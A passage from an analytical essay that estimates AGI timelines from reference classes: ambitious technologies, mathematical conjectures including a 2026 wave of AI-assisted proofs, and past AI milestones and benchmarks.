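| Genetic engineering | 1927: role of DNA unknown | 2020: rapid sequencing and editing of DNA | 93 |
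| Solar power | 1881: first panel | 2017: 2.6% of the world's electrical power | 136 |
| Steam power | 1712: first commercial engine | 1860: 80% of US power | 148 |

The median is 75 years and the mean is 78.

Few of these advances were goals at the start date. In 1895 no physicist was trying to complete the standard model, because nobody knew about most of the particles and forces it describes. No one was trying to build an atom bomb in 1930 either. A commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting* points out that four years before Enrico Fermi oversaw the first nuclear chain reaction, he thought one was probably impossible. Counting from 1939, when physicists began to take a bomb seriously, would cut the bomb's development time from 15 years to six.

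The end dates are also inconsistent. Newcomen's steam engine worked in 1712, so the 148 years measure how long steam power took to spread. The periods for solar power, electrification and the internet also end at wide adoption, and without these four cases the mean falls to 61 years. AGI as Davidson defines it would arrive some time between a first demonstration and wide adoption, because the programs have to cost no more than the people they match. AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* reports that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value, but that the technology then improves quickly.

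### From 75 years to 1/300

If AGI had a 50% chance of taking 75 years or less, the first-trial probability would be 1/76. Davidson's naive conclusion from his list of 11 advances is a range from 1/100 to 1/50. His optimistic estimate of 1/50 gives AGI about a 50% chance of arriving within 50 years of effort. That estimate is reasonable for someone who thinks AGI resembles the faster advances, though only two of the 11 took less than 50 years.

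His cautious estimate, 1/300, gives AGI a 25% chance in its first century. He gives several reasons for going this low. AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list. It may consist of thousands of specialised systems, and developers might not finish the last of them within 100 years. Researchers who explore a new area freely may also succeed more often than those who commit to a goal in advance, in which case AI research could produce something transformative that isn't AGI. Finally, he chose the examples because they succeeded, and for this reason alone he divides the first-trial probability by three, from 1/100 to 1/300.

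He also sets a lower bound on the first-trial probability. Because science has achieved so much in the last few centuries, he thinks it would be overconfident to give AGI less than a 3% chance in 100 years of sustained effort, or less than 1% in 30. Either figure implies a first-trial probability above about 1/3000. He would probably go no lower than 1/1000, which gives AGI a 9% chance in a century.

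### Counting the failures

A list of successes can show how long successful projects took, but it can't show how often projects succeed. The standard correction is to count the years people spent on every goal, including the ones they haven't reached:

rate = number of goals reached ÷ total years spent on all goals

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people reached 11 goals after 75 years each. That is 11 successes in 825 years of effort, or a rate of 1/75 a year. Adding 11 censored cases, goals that people have pursued for 75 years without success, doubles the years of effort to 1,650 and halves the rate to 1/150. Treating the unreached goals as permanent failures would be too pessimistic, because people may reach some of them next year.

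The formula assumes that all the goals are equally hard. The same 1/150 could come from 22 goals of equal difficulty or from 11 easier goals and 11 impossible ones. A forecaster who suspects a mixture like that should use fewer virtual successes.

Davidson's factor of three is a guess, but we can calculate how many failures his list would have to be missing to justify it. Six of his 11 advances took 75 years or less. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 20% chance of success within 75 years, so those six successes would have to come from 30 goals. That means 1/300 fits if Davidson left out 19 comparable goals that people pursued just as long without reaching them. By the same calculation, 1/100 fits if he left out three failures, and 1/1000 fits if he left out 75. Someone who thinks that serious fields fail to reach their grandest aims about twice as often as they succeed should therefore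 choose a probability close to 1/300.

Davidson gives two replies to anyone who thinks the true number of failures is much larger. First, researchers tend to abandon hopeless projects, so a field that continues for decades probably has an achievable goal. Second, most experts consider AGI feasible, which makes it more like the projects that succeeded. Both points are fair, but nuclear fusion research has been well funded for decades, and most experts in it believe its goal is feasible, yet it still hasn't reached that goal.

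### Flight, fusion, gold and long life

Four long-standing goals show how much a forecast depends on which cases the forecaster includes and when they start counting the years.

- **Powered flight.** George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings in 1799, and the Wright brothers flew one with an engine in 1903, 104 years later. But people had dreamed of flying long before Cayley. The earliest date that Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, gives for aviation is 630 BC, which makes the wait more than 2,500 years.
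- **Controlled fusion.** Physicists in the United States began a research programme in 1951. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it. No power station runs on fusion yet, 75 years after the start.
- **Turning other metals into gold.** Alchemists were trying by about AD 300. Ernest Rutherford turned nitrogen into oxygen in 1919, and physicists have since made minute quantities of gold from mercury and bismuth, at far more than the price of gold. Whether this counts as success depends on whether the goal includes a limit on cost, as Davidson's definition of AGI does.
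- **Greatly extended lifespan.** The Chinese emperor Qin Shi Huang sent an expedition to find an elixir of life in 219 BC. Modern proposals to repair the damage that causes ageing date from about 2000. The longest documented life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

The table below adds these cases to Davidson's list. The last column gives the chance, as of the end of 2026, that AGI arrives by the end of 2036, calculated using each rate as the first-trial probability, with one virtual success.

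| Cases counted | Goals reached | Years of effort | Rate per year | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's list without the four adoption cases | 7 | 426 | 1/61 | 7.1% |
| Davidson's full list | 11 | 860 | 1/78 | 6.4% |
| Full list and fusion | 11 | 935 | 1/85 | 6.1% |
| Full list, fusion, and long life from 2000 | 11 | 961 | 1/87 | 6.0% |
| Full list, fusion, and long life from 219 BC | 11 | 3,179 | 1/289 | 2.7% |
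| The same, with cheap gold from AD 300 | 11 | 4,905 | 1/446 | 1.9% |
| The same, with flight running from 630 BC to 1903 | 11 | 7,368 | 1/670 | 1.3% |

Adding modern failures barely changes the forecast because each one adds only a few decades. Adding ancient goals changes it a lot, and whether people eventually reached them makes little difference. For example, counting transmutation as a success in 1919 changes the 1/446 to 1/400.

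But Davidson counts a year as a trial only if a serious field made a sustained effort, and a few alchemists heating metals would hardly meet that standard. When he counted trials for AGI from 5000 BC, he gave all the years before 1956 a combined weight of at most 220 modern years. If that limit also applies to flight, gold and long life, the rate in the last row rises to at least 1/151, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to at least 4.3%.

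Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested using "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" as a reference class, such as immortality, teleportation, soothsaying and making gold cheaply from lead. Davidson replies that forecasts for these goals should use different inputs, including an earlier start date and a higher probability that the goal is impossible. Few people work on alchemy today, whereas the AI workforce is growing fast. Human brains also prove that general intelligence can exist, though not that people can build it in a machine. The reviewers' examples also include a goal that people have achieved, flying to the moon.

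### Larger collections of cases

Eleven hand-picked examples are a small sample. Two larger collections exist, though both concern sudden jumps in progress instead of goals reached.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, studied 37 technological trends. Grace (2020) reports ten events that each clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. One was the steamship *Great Eastern*, which was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size. AI Impacts (2015) warns that it picked trends likely to contain such jumps, so its results give only a loose upper limit on how common they are.

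Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity and that 12 of those had a big one. The average wait from the first mention of a technology to its first big discontinuity was 1,055 years. When he left out printing and counted only from 1750 onward, the average fell to 88 years, or a rate of about 1% a year.

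Sempere's 88-year average also covers only the technologies that had a big jump, so it is weaker independent support for Davidson's 78 than it looks. He estimates that a stricter test would confirm about four of his 12. When he allows for the technologies without a big jump, he gets about 0.1% a year, a tenth of the first figure. He may also have been generous in identifying jumps. AI Impacts investigated eight of the same technologies and found discontinuities in three, while Sempere marked seven of the eight as plausibly big.

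Neither collection provides a success rate for research goals. Even the technologies without a jump in Sempere's sample were built, and they improved gradually. Wikipedia's editors had little reason to list technologies that nobody managed to build. AGI could also arrive by gradual improvement, without a jump that either method would detect.

A fairer sample would be technologies chosen for their ambition before anyone checked how they turned out. *Overview*, a guide to a dataset on how research fields grow, describes a sample close to this. Its compilers chose ten important and ambitious technologies, including RNA vaccines, quantum computing, fusion reactors, atomically precise manufacturing and the repair of ageing. People have received billions of doses of RNA vaccines, but no fusion reactor supplies power yet. However, the compilers recorded when each field became self-sustaining rather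 than when it reached its goal, and a field can sustain itself for decades without doing so.

Old forecasts are another source of lists made without hindsight. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes a 1964 survey in which RAND, an American research institute, asked participants to name breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. A panel that later scored their list judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Their record is much better than 1/300 a year would suggest. However, Kahn and Wiener chose innovations they considered very likely, and few were as ambitious as AGI.

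*Timing Technology*, an essay about the MIT Media Lab and other technological visionaries, argues that many of them were right about what would happen but that acting on their forecasts would have been unwise. It also notes that many successful startups came after a long list of others had failed at much the same thing. If that is typical, a goal can be achievable even though most projects that aim at it fail.

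### Two ceilings

Davidson uses two more reference classes to keep the first-trial probability from being too high. One consists of developments that transformed work and society. If such developments are rare, the chance of AGI in a given year must be low, because it can't exceed the chance of any such development that year.

Davidson assumes that two such events have happened so far, most likely the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He makes the chance of one in each year proportional to that year's technological progress, rather than spreading the two evenly over the roughly 12,000 years since farming began, which would give one every 6,000 years. He concludes that the first-trial probability should be below 1/130.

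This ceiling depends on how many developments qualify. Open Philanthropy argues that the industrial revolution changed human wellbeing and power far more than anything else in recorded history, including what people call the second and third industrial revolutions. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, treats steam, electricity and information technology as three comparable cases. If the ceiling is proportional to the number of events, it is 1/260 for one event and about 1/87 for three. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then at most 2.9% for one event, 4.8% for Davidson's two and 6.0% for three.

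People sometimes object that AGI would change the world too much to be realistic. The ceiling quantifies that objection, and it isn't especially low. Davidson also notes that no past development may have had effects comparable to AGI's, in which case the reference class is empty.

*AGI is not a milestone* argues that AGI would not suddenly change AI's effects, because industries need many complementary innovations before they can benefit from it, and those spread at the speed of human institutions. If so, AGI could arrive decades before any transformation. The rarity of transformations would then be weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, and the ceiling may not apply at all.

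Davidson derives the other ceiling by checking whether the method gives sensible results for other technologies. He supposes that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and that each deserved the same first-trial probability as AGI. He expects fewer than 0.5 of the ten to succeed within a decade, which limits that probability to at most 1/100. If he expected fewer than 0.25, the ceiling would be 1/300.

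These numbers fit if each field has already failed for about 100 years. A first-trial probability of 1/100 would by then have fallen to 1/200 a year, so the expected number of successes from ten technologies over ten years is 10 × 10 × 1/200, or 0.5. A first-trial probability of 1/300 would have fallen to 1/400 a year, and the expected number is 0.25.

On that reading, the limit of 0.5 is not very firm. It is Davidson's own expectation about the coming decade, and he puts very little weight on the exact numbers. Doubling the first-trial probability to 1/50, though, raises the expected number only from about 0.5 to 0.6, because a century of failure has removed most of the difference.

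Davidson's optimistic 1/50 is above both ceilings, while 1/300 is below the first and equal to the stricter version of the second. Of his four reference classes, he considers ambitious technologies the most informative and mathematical conjectures, which suggest about 1/170, the least. He combines the classes by judgment instead of a formula, and says that if he had to pick one number, it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher".

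### How much AGI resembles the listed technologies

AGI has more in common with powered flight than with the elixir of life. It has a large scientific field, rich backers and a working example in nature, as flight had in birds. The main difference is that AGI has to match people at virtually every cognitive task, whereas the Wright brothers succeeded without matching birds at landing on branches or hunting at night. Antibiotics are perhaps a closer parallel, since researchers had to find many drugs for many kinds of infection. They introduced most of today's antibiotic classes within 62 years, but AGI has a harder standard to meet because it requires virtually all tasks rather than most.

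Hindsight also makes the listed advances look more predictable than they were. Someone who expected great progress in physics in 1895 would have been right, but could not have named the standard model. AI researchers named their goal in 1956, so they had fewer ways to succeed than a field that gets credit for whatever it discovers. This is a good reason to go below the list's 1/78, and Davidson's 1/300 seems a reasonable allowance for both this and the missing failures. Going below 1/1000 would require far more than 75 comparable failures, and nobody has listed anything close to that many among serious modern research fields.

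## How long famous mathematical conjectures took to settle

Davidson's list of technologies has blurred start and end dates and contains only successes. Both problems are smaller for his fourth reference class, notable mathematical conjectures. A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians suspect is true but can't yet prove. It usually dates from a particular year and stays open until someone proves or refutes it. Lists of conjectures also include unsettled ones. Davidson adds that the conjectures were "not explicitly selected for difficulty".

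### A half-life of about a century

Bergal explains in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that AI Impacts researchers collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, looked up when each was posed and settled, and updated the list in 2020. Many were still open, so their times to resolution are censored.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator includes a conjecture that is still open up to its present age and then drops it. At each age when a conjecture was settled, the estimator takes all the conjectures known to have reached that age unsolved and calculates the share that stayed open. Multiplying these shares up to a given age estimates the fraction of conjectures still open at that age.

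The resulting curve is close to an exponential, meaning that the fraction still open halves over every period of a fixed length. Bergal's summary gives this half-life as about 100 years. Converted to a yearly rate, that is:

rate = ln 2 ÷ half-life = 0.693/100 = 1/144

Davidson quotes 1/170 instead. The difference comes from rounding, because the fitted curve has a half-life of 117 years, and 0.693/117 is 1/169. A first-trial probability of 1/170 gives a 4.0% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and 24% by the end of 2100. Using 1/144 gives 4.5% and 26%.

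An exponential curve also implies that a conjecture open for 150 years is as likely to be settled next year as one posed last year, which contradicts Lindy's law. Someone who treated AGI as a member of this class would therefore learn nothing from 70 years of failure, and would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1 − e^(−10/169), or 5.7%. The constant rate is a little surprising, because in a mixture of easy and hard conjectures the easy ones should be settled first and the rate should drop with age. Perhaps famous conjectures are all about equally hard, or perhaps the growing number of mathematicians made up for the difficulty of the problems that were left.

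Bergal lists several possible biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the rate look too high. Hard conjectures may become more famous, which would make it look too low. Very recent solutions may also be easier to remember. The last hundred years of the curve rest on few conjectures. The fit leaves out the final point, at 750 years, because the curve reaches zero there and the spreadsheet function couldn't handle that value.

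The dates can also be less clear than they look. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of the problems went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. Erdős also stated some problems ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

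### A steady rate in a growing field

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, had already studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which 60 were settled and 84 open. The simplest model that fitted the data gave each open conjecture a constant 1% chance of being settled each year. This implies an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69, so their conjectures were settled faster than Bergal's, although both summaries contain the figure of 100 years. Hisano and Sornette had limited confidence in the 1% estimate. Other distributions fitted about as well, and they thought the list was missing many conjectures that had taken between a few years and a few decades, since a problem has to stay unsolved for a while to become famous.

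In *New Scientist*, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used how long it took to solve 18 earlier problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that P versus NP would be settled by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. One reader objected that they had looked only at solved problems. Another critic wrote that the method assumes a stable process, while the number of mathematicians and their tools have changed enormously.

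Hisano and Sornette's own estimate for 2024 was 41%. P versus NP is still open, which is not much evidence against either forecast. But the 41% looks wrong because it is the chance that a rate of 1% a year gives over all 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. By 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years, so a constant rate gives only an 11% chance of a solution in the remaining 12.

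For a long time the data didn't support the critic's worry about stability, though the worry was reasonable. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, looked at 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in how long they had taken, even though the number of scientific publications grew exponentially. With only 61 cases, they could easily have missed a modest change. One possible explanation is that each conjecture received roughly the same amount of attention as before, since Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population. In AI research, by contrast, a growing workforce has been pursuing the same goal.

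The conjectures are Davidson's best data, but he ranks them as his least informative class because he doubts that settling one is much like developing AGI. His doubt is reasonable, since a conjecture is a single statement that one person with the right idea can settle, whereas AGI needs a huge range of abilities. Bergal claims only that the data may help with forecasts of open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that those resemble mathematical ones.

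### What happened in 2026

The rate stopped being steady in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during a wave of proofs by AI systems and people working with them. That is about 90 times the 0.35 or so solutions expected from 100 open problems in six months at a rate of 1/144 per problem per year.

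AI Impacts took its conjectures from Wikipedia, while djbinder's list contains the problems that mathematicians write about most. But the history of djbinder's list gives a similar baseline. The 32 solutions outnumber those of 1992 to 2025 combined, so the average over those 34 years was less than one a year. The previous record for a single year was four.

The most famous of the solved problems is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). It limits the gap between the number of primes below x and a known approximation to roughly the square root of x. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof by one of its models of a weaker limit, roughly x^(7/8). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis,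 which he had found with the company's model Claude. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

The problem was 167 years old when it was solved. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed with several different checkers that the steps were valid.

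Two other proofs settled much younger problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses OpenAI's October release, which included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, posed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast method can beat the standard approximations unless P equals NP. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP. According to *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026), computer scientists had treated this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. Problems that were 24, nearly 50 and 167 years old were therefore all settled within seven weeks, and their ages would not have helped predict which would be settled first.

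The October release also shows how the effort had changed. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published papers on 372 of them. About 63% of the 372 were full solutions, and most of the rest solved special cases. A typical result took about three hours of computation, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. Only about a fifth were counterexamples, so most of the model's successes did not come from disproving conjectures.

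The figure of 4,000 matters because it includes the problems that weren't solved. When OpenAI published ten results in August, each on a problem that had seen no progress for at least a decade, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them. In October, about 6% of the problems attempted were fully solved. At Bergal's fitted rate, it would take ten years for 6% of a set of conjectures to be solved. The comparison is loose, since most of the 4,000 problems were less famous than the conjectures on Wikipedia and may have been easier.

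When only mathematicians worked on these conjectures, each one got whatever attention they could spare that year, which for many must have been close to none. A model can attempt thousands of problems in a single project. The rate of 1/144 a year therefore reflected the supply of mathematicians as well as the difficulty of the problems. It stopped applying when models began working on the problems, despite six decades of steady data, because there had been no comparable effort in those decades.

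Forecasts based on the outside view were not the only ones that missed this. The question *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, on the prediction site Manifold, covers the conjectures that Wikipedia listed as open on 1 August 2025, including the Unique Games Conjecture. In late 2025, traders gave AI a 13% chance of solving any of them before 2027, counting only proofs where AI did more than 90% of the work. The market was small and used play money, but the traders could see what AI systems were doing at the time.

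That list would also be fairer to compare with the AI Impacts data, because it comes from Wikipedia and was fixed before the wave began. At the old rate, about one of the 129 should have been settled by now. At least two have been, the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, and a full count would show how much of the 90-fold jump is due to djbinder's choice of problems.

### Freezing the class

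One could recalculate the rate with the new data. If 32 of every 100 open problems are settled every six months, the half-life is about eleven months, and a given problem has a 54% chance of being settled within a year. As a first-trial probability for AGI, that would be higher than Laplace's 50%, and it would be based on a kind of research that nobody could do in 1956.

It isn't a reliable rate for mathematics either. AI probably solved the problems that were easier for it first, so the remaining 68 may take longer. The 32 solutions also aren't independent, since they arrived together as models improved, and some proofs depend on others. For example, OpenAI's model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that this proof relies on two other new results from the same release.

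It is better to base the prior on the reference class as it stood before AI began to settle conjectures on its own. The 2026 proofs are evidence of what AI systems can do, so they belong in a later update to that prior. The 2020 version of the AI Impacts data is early enough, and a cutoff at the end of 2025 would probably work too.

The whole list has to be frozen at that date, with every conjecture still open then treated as censored. Leaving out AI's proofs and counting only those by people isn't enough, because AI is now solving problems that people might otherwise have solved. If it solves the easier ones, the human rate will appear to fall sharply.

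A frozen class gives a usable estimate of how fast people settle hard problems without AI, and so of how much progress to expect over most of the 70 years since Dartmouth. It is less reliable for the next ten years because AI systems now do part of the research on AI. Davidson's other technologies have the same weakness, since people did that research without AI too. If AI speeds up AI research even a tenth as much as it sped up the solution of famous conjectures, all these rates are too low for the coming decade.

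Two differences suggest a smaller effect for AGI. A computer can check a proof, but no program can certify that a system is AGI. Training one frontier model also costs hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with perhaps a few hundred for a failed attempt at a proof.

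## How long past AI goals took to reach

AI researchers have also set themselves many goals smaller than AGI. These come from the same field, so they look like a closer reference class than steam power or number theory. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, described how a computer could choose a move by looking ahead and scoring the positions that might follow. He wanted only a "tolerably good game" and hoped the solution would help with harder problems. He thought machines for translation and logical deduction were possible "in the immediate future".

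In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes their speech. The chess goal took 40 years to reach. In an email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

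### From stated goal to success

Each duration in the table runs from the first serious statement of the goal, or from the first attempt if that is the clearest early date, to the first widely accepted success by human standards.

| Goal | Start | Success | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best draughts players | 1951: first attempt | 1994 | 43 |
| Beat the world chess champion | 1950: Shannon's paper | 1997: Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov | 47 |
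| Beat the best Go players | About 1968: first attempt | 2017 | 49 |
| Transcribe conversation as well as people do | 1971: the US defence agency ARPA funds speech research | 2016: Microsoft matches professional transcribers | 45 |
| Predict protein structures | 1994: first CASP contest | 2020: AlphaFold 2 rivals laboratory measurements | 26 |
| Win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2019: IMO Grand Challenge | 2025: Gemini Deep Think | 6 |
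| Pass the Turing test | 1950: Alan Turing's paper | 2025: GPT-4.5 | 75 |
| Prove an important new theorem | 1957: Simon and Newell's prediction | 2026: the wave of AI proofs | 69 |
| Translate as well as professionals | 1950: Shannon's list | Not yet | 76 so far |
| Beat the human World Cup winners at football | 1997: first RoboCup | Not yet | 29 so far |
| Drive anywhere a person can | 2004: first DARPA Grand Challenge | Not yet | 22 so far |
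| Do ordinary housework | 2006: first RoboCup@Home | Not yet | 20 so far |

The draughts dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). For Go, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives a range that implies a first attempt in about 1968.

The eight successes took a median of 46 years. They add up to 360 years of effort, which is a rate of 1/45 a year. The four unmet goals are censored cases, and including them raises the total to 507 years and lowers the rate to 1/63. The median barely moves, from 46 to 47 years by the Kaplan–Meier method. Used as first-trial probabilities, with one virtual success, the two rates give an 8.1% and a 7.0% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. (AGI itself is not among the unmet goals because the forecast already counts its 70 years of failure.)

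Several of the end dates are debatable. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. If that was an important new theorem, the median for the successes falls to 44 years. ARPA's original target for speech was a 1,000-word vocabulary, which a Carnegie Mellon system reached in 1976. Using that date gives a median of 45. Microsoft reported in 2018 that its translations of Chinese news were as good as human ones, though other researchers disputed this when they compared whole documents. Counting it as a success gives a median of 47.

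The Turing test also needs a definition. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decide which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a humanlike persona. Without that instruction, they chose it 36% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

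### Moving the start date

The count for chess could start much earlier than 1950. Shannon mentions a machine built in 1914 by Leonardo Torres y Quevedo that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a king. Counting from then makes the wait 83 years. Dr. Dobb's dates one of the first chess programs, at Los Alamos, to 1956, and counting from then makes the wait 41 years. The forecast for AGI by 2036 is about 8% whether the count starts from Shannon's paper or from the Los Alamos program.

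Counting from the first well-funded attempt on the title makes far more difference. In 1989, IBM hired the team that built Deep Blue to beat Kasparov, according to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*, and they did so eight years later. The University of Alberta began work on its winning draughts program in 1989, and DeepMind began work on AlphaGo in about 2014. On average, the three projects took about five years to succeed.

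A forecaster who counts this way has to use a later start date for AGI too. DeepMind's founders set up the company in 2010 to build AGI, so the count might be 16 failed years instead of 70. With a first-trial probability of 1/5, that gives a 33% chance of AGI by 2036.

That figure is badly biased. We know which chess project to count only because it won, and IBM hired its team after they had built the first program to defeat a grandmaster. The figure leaves out decades of earlier failed attempts. We don't yet know whether today's AGI companies correspond to IBM in 1989 or to one of those attempts. Counting from when the goal was first stated avoids this problem and matches the 1956 start date for AGI.

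### Tests that last months

More recent goals have mostly been benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. Many have fallen quickly:

- SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, appeared in May 2019. Models passed its human baseline in January 2021, after 20 months.
- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared in November 2023. Models went from 33% to the expert level of 70% within 15 months, according to a chart reproduced in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026).
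- ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, appeared on 25 March 2026. People could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored 0.26%, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and it scored 99.9%.

The last score depends on the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved the model's reasoning between requests, but 62.7% when the model could keep only its own notes.

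These examples stand out, but broader surveys find something similar. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) reports that on nearly all benchmarks released before 2025, at least one family of models had scored 80% or more. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied 60 language benchmarks and found that 29 could no longer reliably separate the top five models. Those 29 included 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old.

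That gap is surprisingly small. If 43% of benchmarks saturate within two years, and the rest keep saturating at the same rate, about 75% should be saturated after five. Newer benchmarks may saturate faster, or the old ones in the sample may be unusually durable, because Akhtar and colleagues mostly chose benchmarks that developers still used, and developers tend to drop those that no longer show differences between models. Saturation by their measure also doesn't necessarily mean success, because models can have similar scores that are all low.

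### Faster progress or nearer goals?

One explanation for the shorter times is that AI is improving faster. Another is that researchers now choose goals closer to what their systems can already do.

Benchmark designers have good reason to choose nearby goals, because a test on which every model scores zero can't show which model is better. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models start with scores between 0.1% and 10%. By contrast, Ofir Press, who created the programming benchmark SWE-bench, would set questions so hard that models three times as good would still score zero. ARC Prize designs each benchmark in its series to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and replaces it as models catch up. Shannon had no chess programs to compare, so he had no reason to choose a nearby goal.

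But AI has also mastered some tests sooner than their designers expected. Stanford HAI reports that models have reached near-top scores within months on tests meant to challenge them for years. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people in unfamiliar games, but Astra used fewer than the typical person on 96% of levels. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best Anthropic model scored below 10% in early 2026, and its successor Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

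A better test is to look only at gaps that nobody could have redefined, such as the one between a beginner and the best human players. Programs took more than 30 years to cross it in draughts and in Go, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that they took about 49 in chess. On GPQA, skilled people from other fields scored 34% even with web access, and models went from roughly that level to the experts' in 15 months. Answering multiple-choice questions is not much like playing Go, but the difference in time is very large.

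The older goals in the table point the same way:

| Period | Years of effort on the 12 goals | Goals reached | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 to 2015 | 428 | 2 | 1/214 |
| 2016 to 2026 | 79 | 6 | 1/13 |

Leaving out protein structures and the Mathematical Olympiad, both fairly recent goals, changes the rates only to 1/204 and 1/17. Researchers set the other goals decades ago, so nearer targets can't explain why they reached so many after 2015. The jump is probably smaller than it looks, because a list written in 2026 favours recently reached goals and the dividing line was chosen after seeing the results. Still, moving the line to 2010 leaves the same two successes before it and six after.

 

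A constant rate of 1/63 therefore describes these goals poorly. The recent rate belongs in a later update, as with the mathematical conjectures. The rate up to 2015 gives a 3.4% chance of AGI by 2036, not far above the 2.6% from Davidson's 1/300.

### Winning without general intelligence

The main objection to using this list is that people expected several of these goals to require general intelligence, and machines reached them without it. Shannon wrote that skilful chess was generally thought to require "thinking". A machine that played well would force people either to accept that thinking could be mechanised or to narrow what they meant by the word, and most people narrowed it. Shortly before Kasparov's defeat, *ComputerChess History* predicted that fast hardware and sophisticated software would conquer "a domain thought to be uniquely human". In 1996 Deep Blue could examine 100 million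 chess positions a second but couldn't play draughts.

Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov was weak evidence about AGI, because a machine that searched so many positions would have won at about the same time whether AGI was 30 years away or 300. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1. People who had expected chess to require general intelligence mainly learned that it doesn't.

The Turing test has also proved a poor proxy. Jones's co-author Benjamin Bergen thinks it increasingly measures humanlikeness, because the models passed partly by making human mistakes.

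The objection is weaker for the latest successes, because general-purpose models achieved them. OpenAI did not build GPT-4.5 specifically to pass the Turing test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one model that solves research-level mathematics problems, writes software and operates ordinary computer programs. One system that reaches many unrelated goals is much better evidence of general ability than a separate system for each goal.

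Astra's result on ARC Prize's games is still incomplete evidence of AGI. The model scores 41% on AutomationBench, one of OpenAI's tests of professional work, and 57% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Stanford HAI notes that AI won Olympiad gold in 2025, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right only 50% of the time, compared with 90% for people. ARC Prize does not consider Astra's result proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

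### One more item, or the last?

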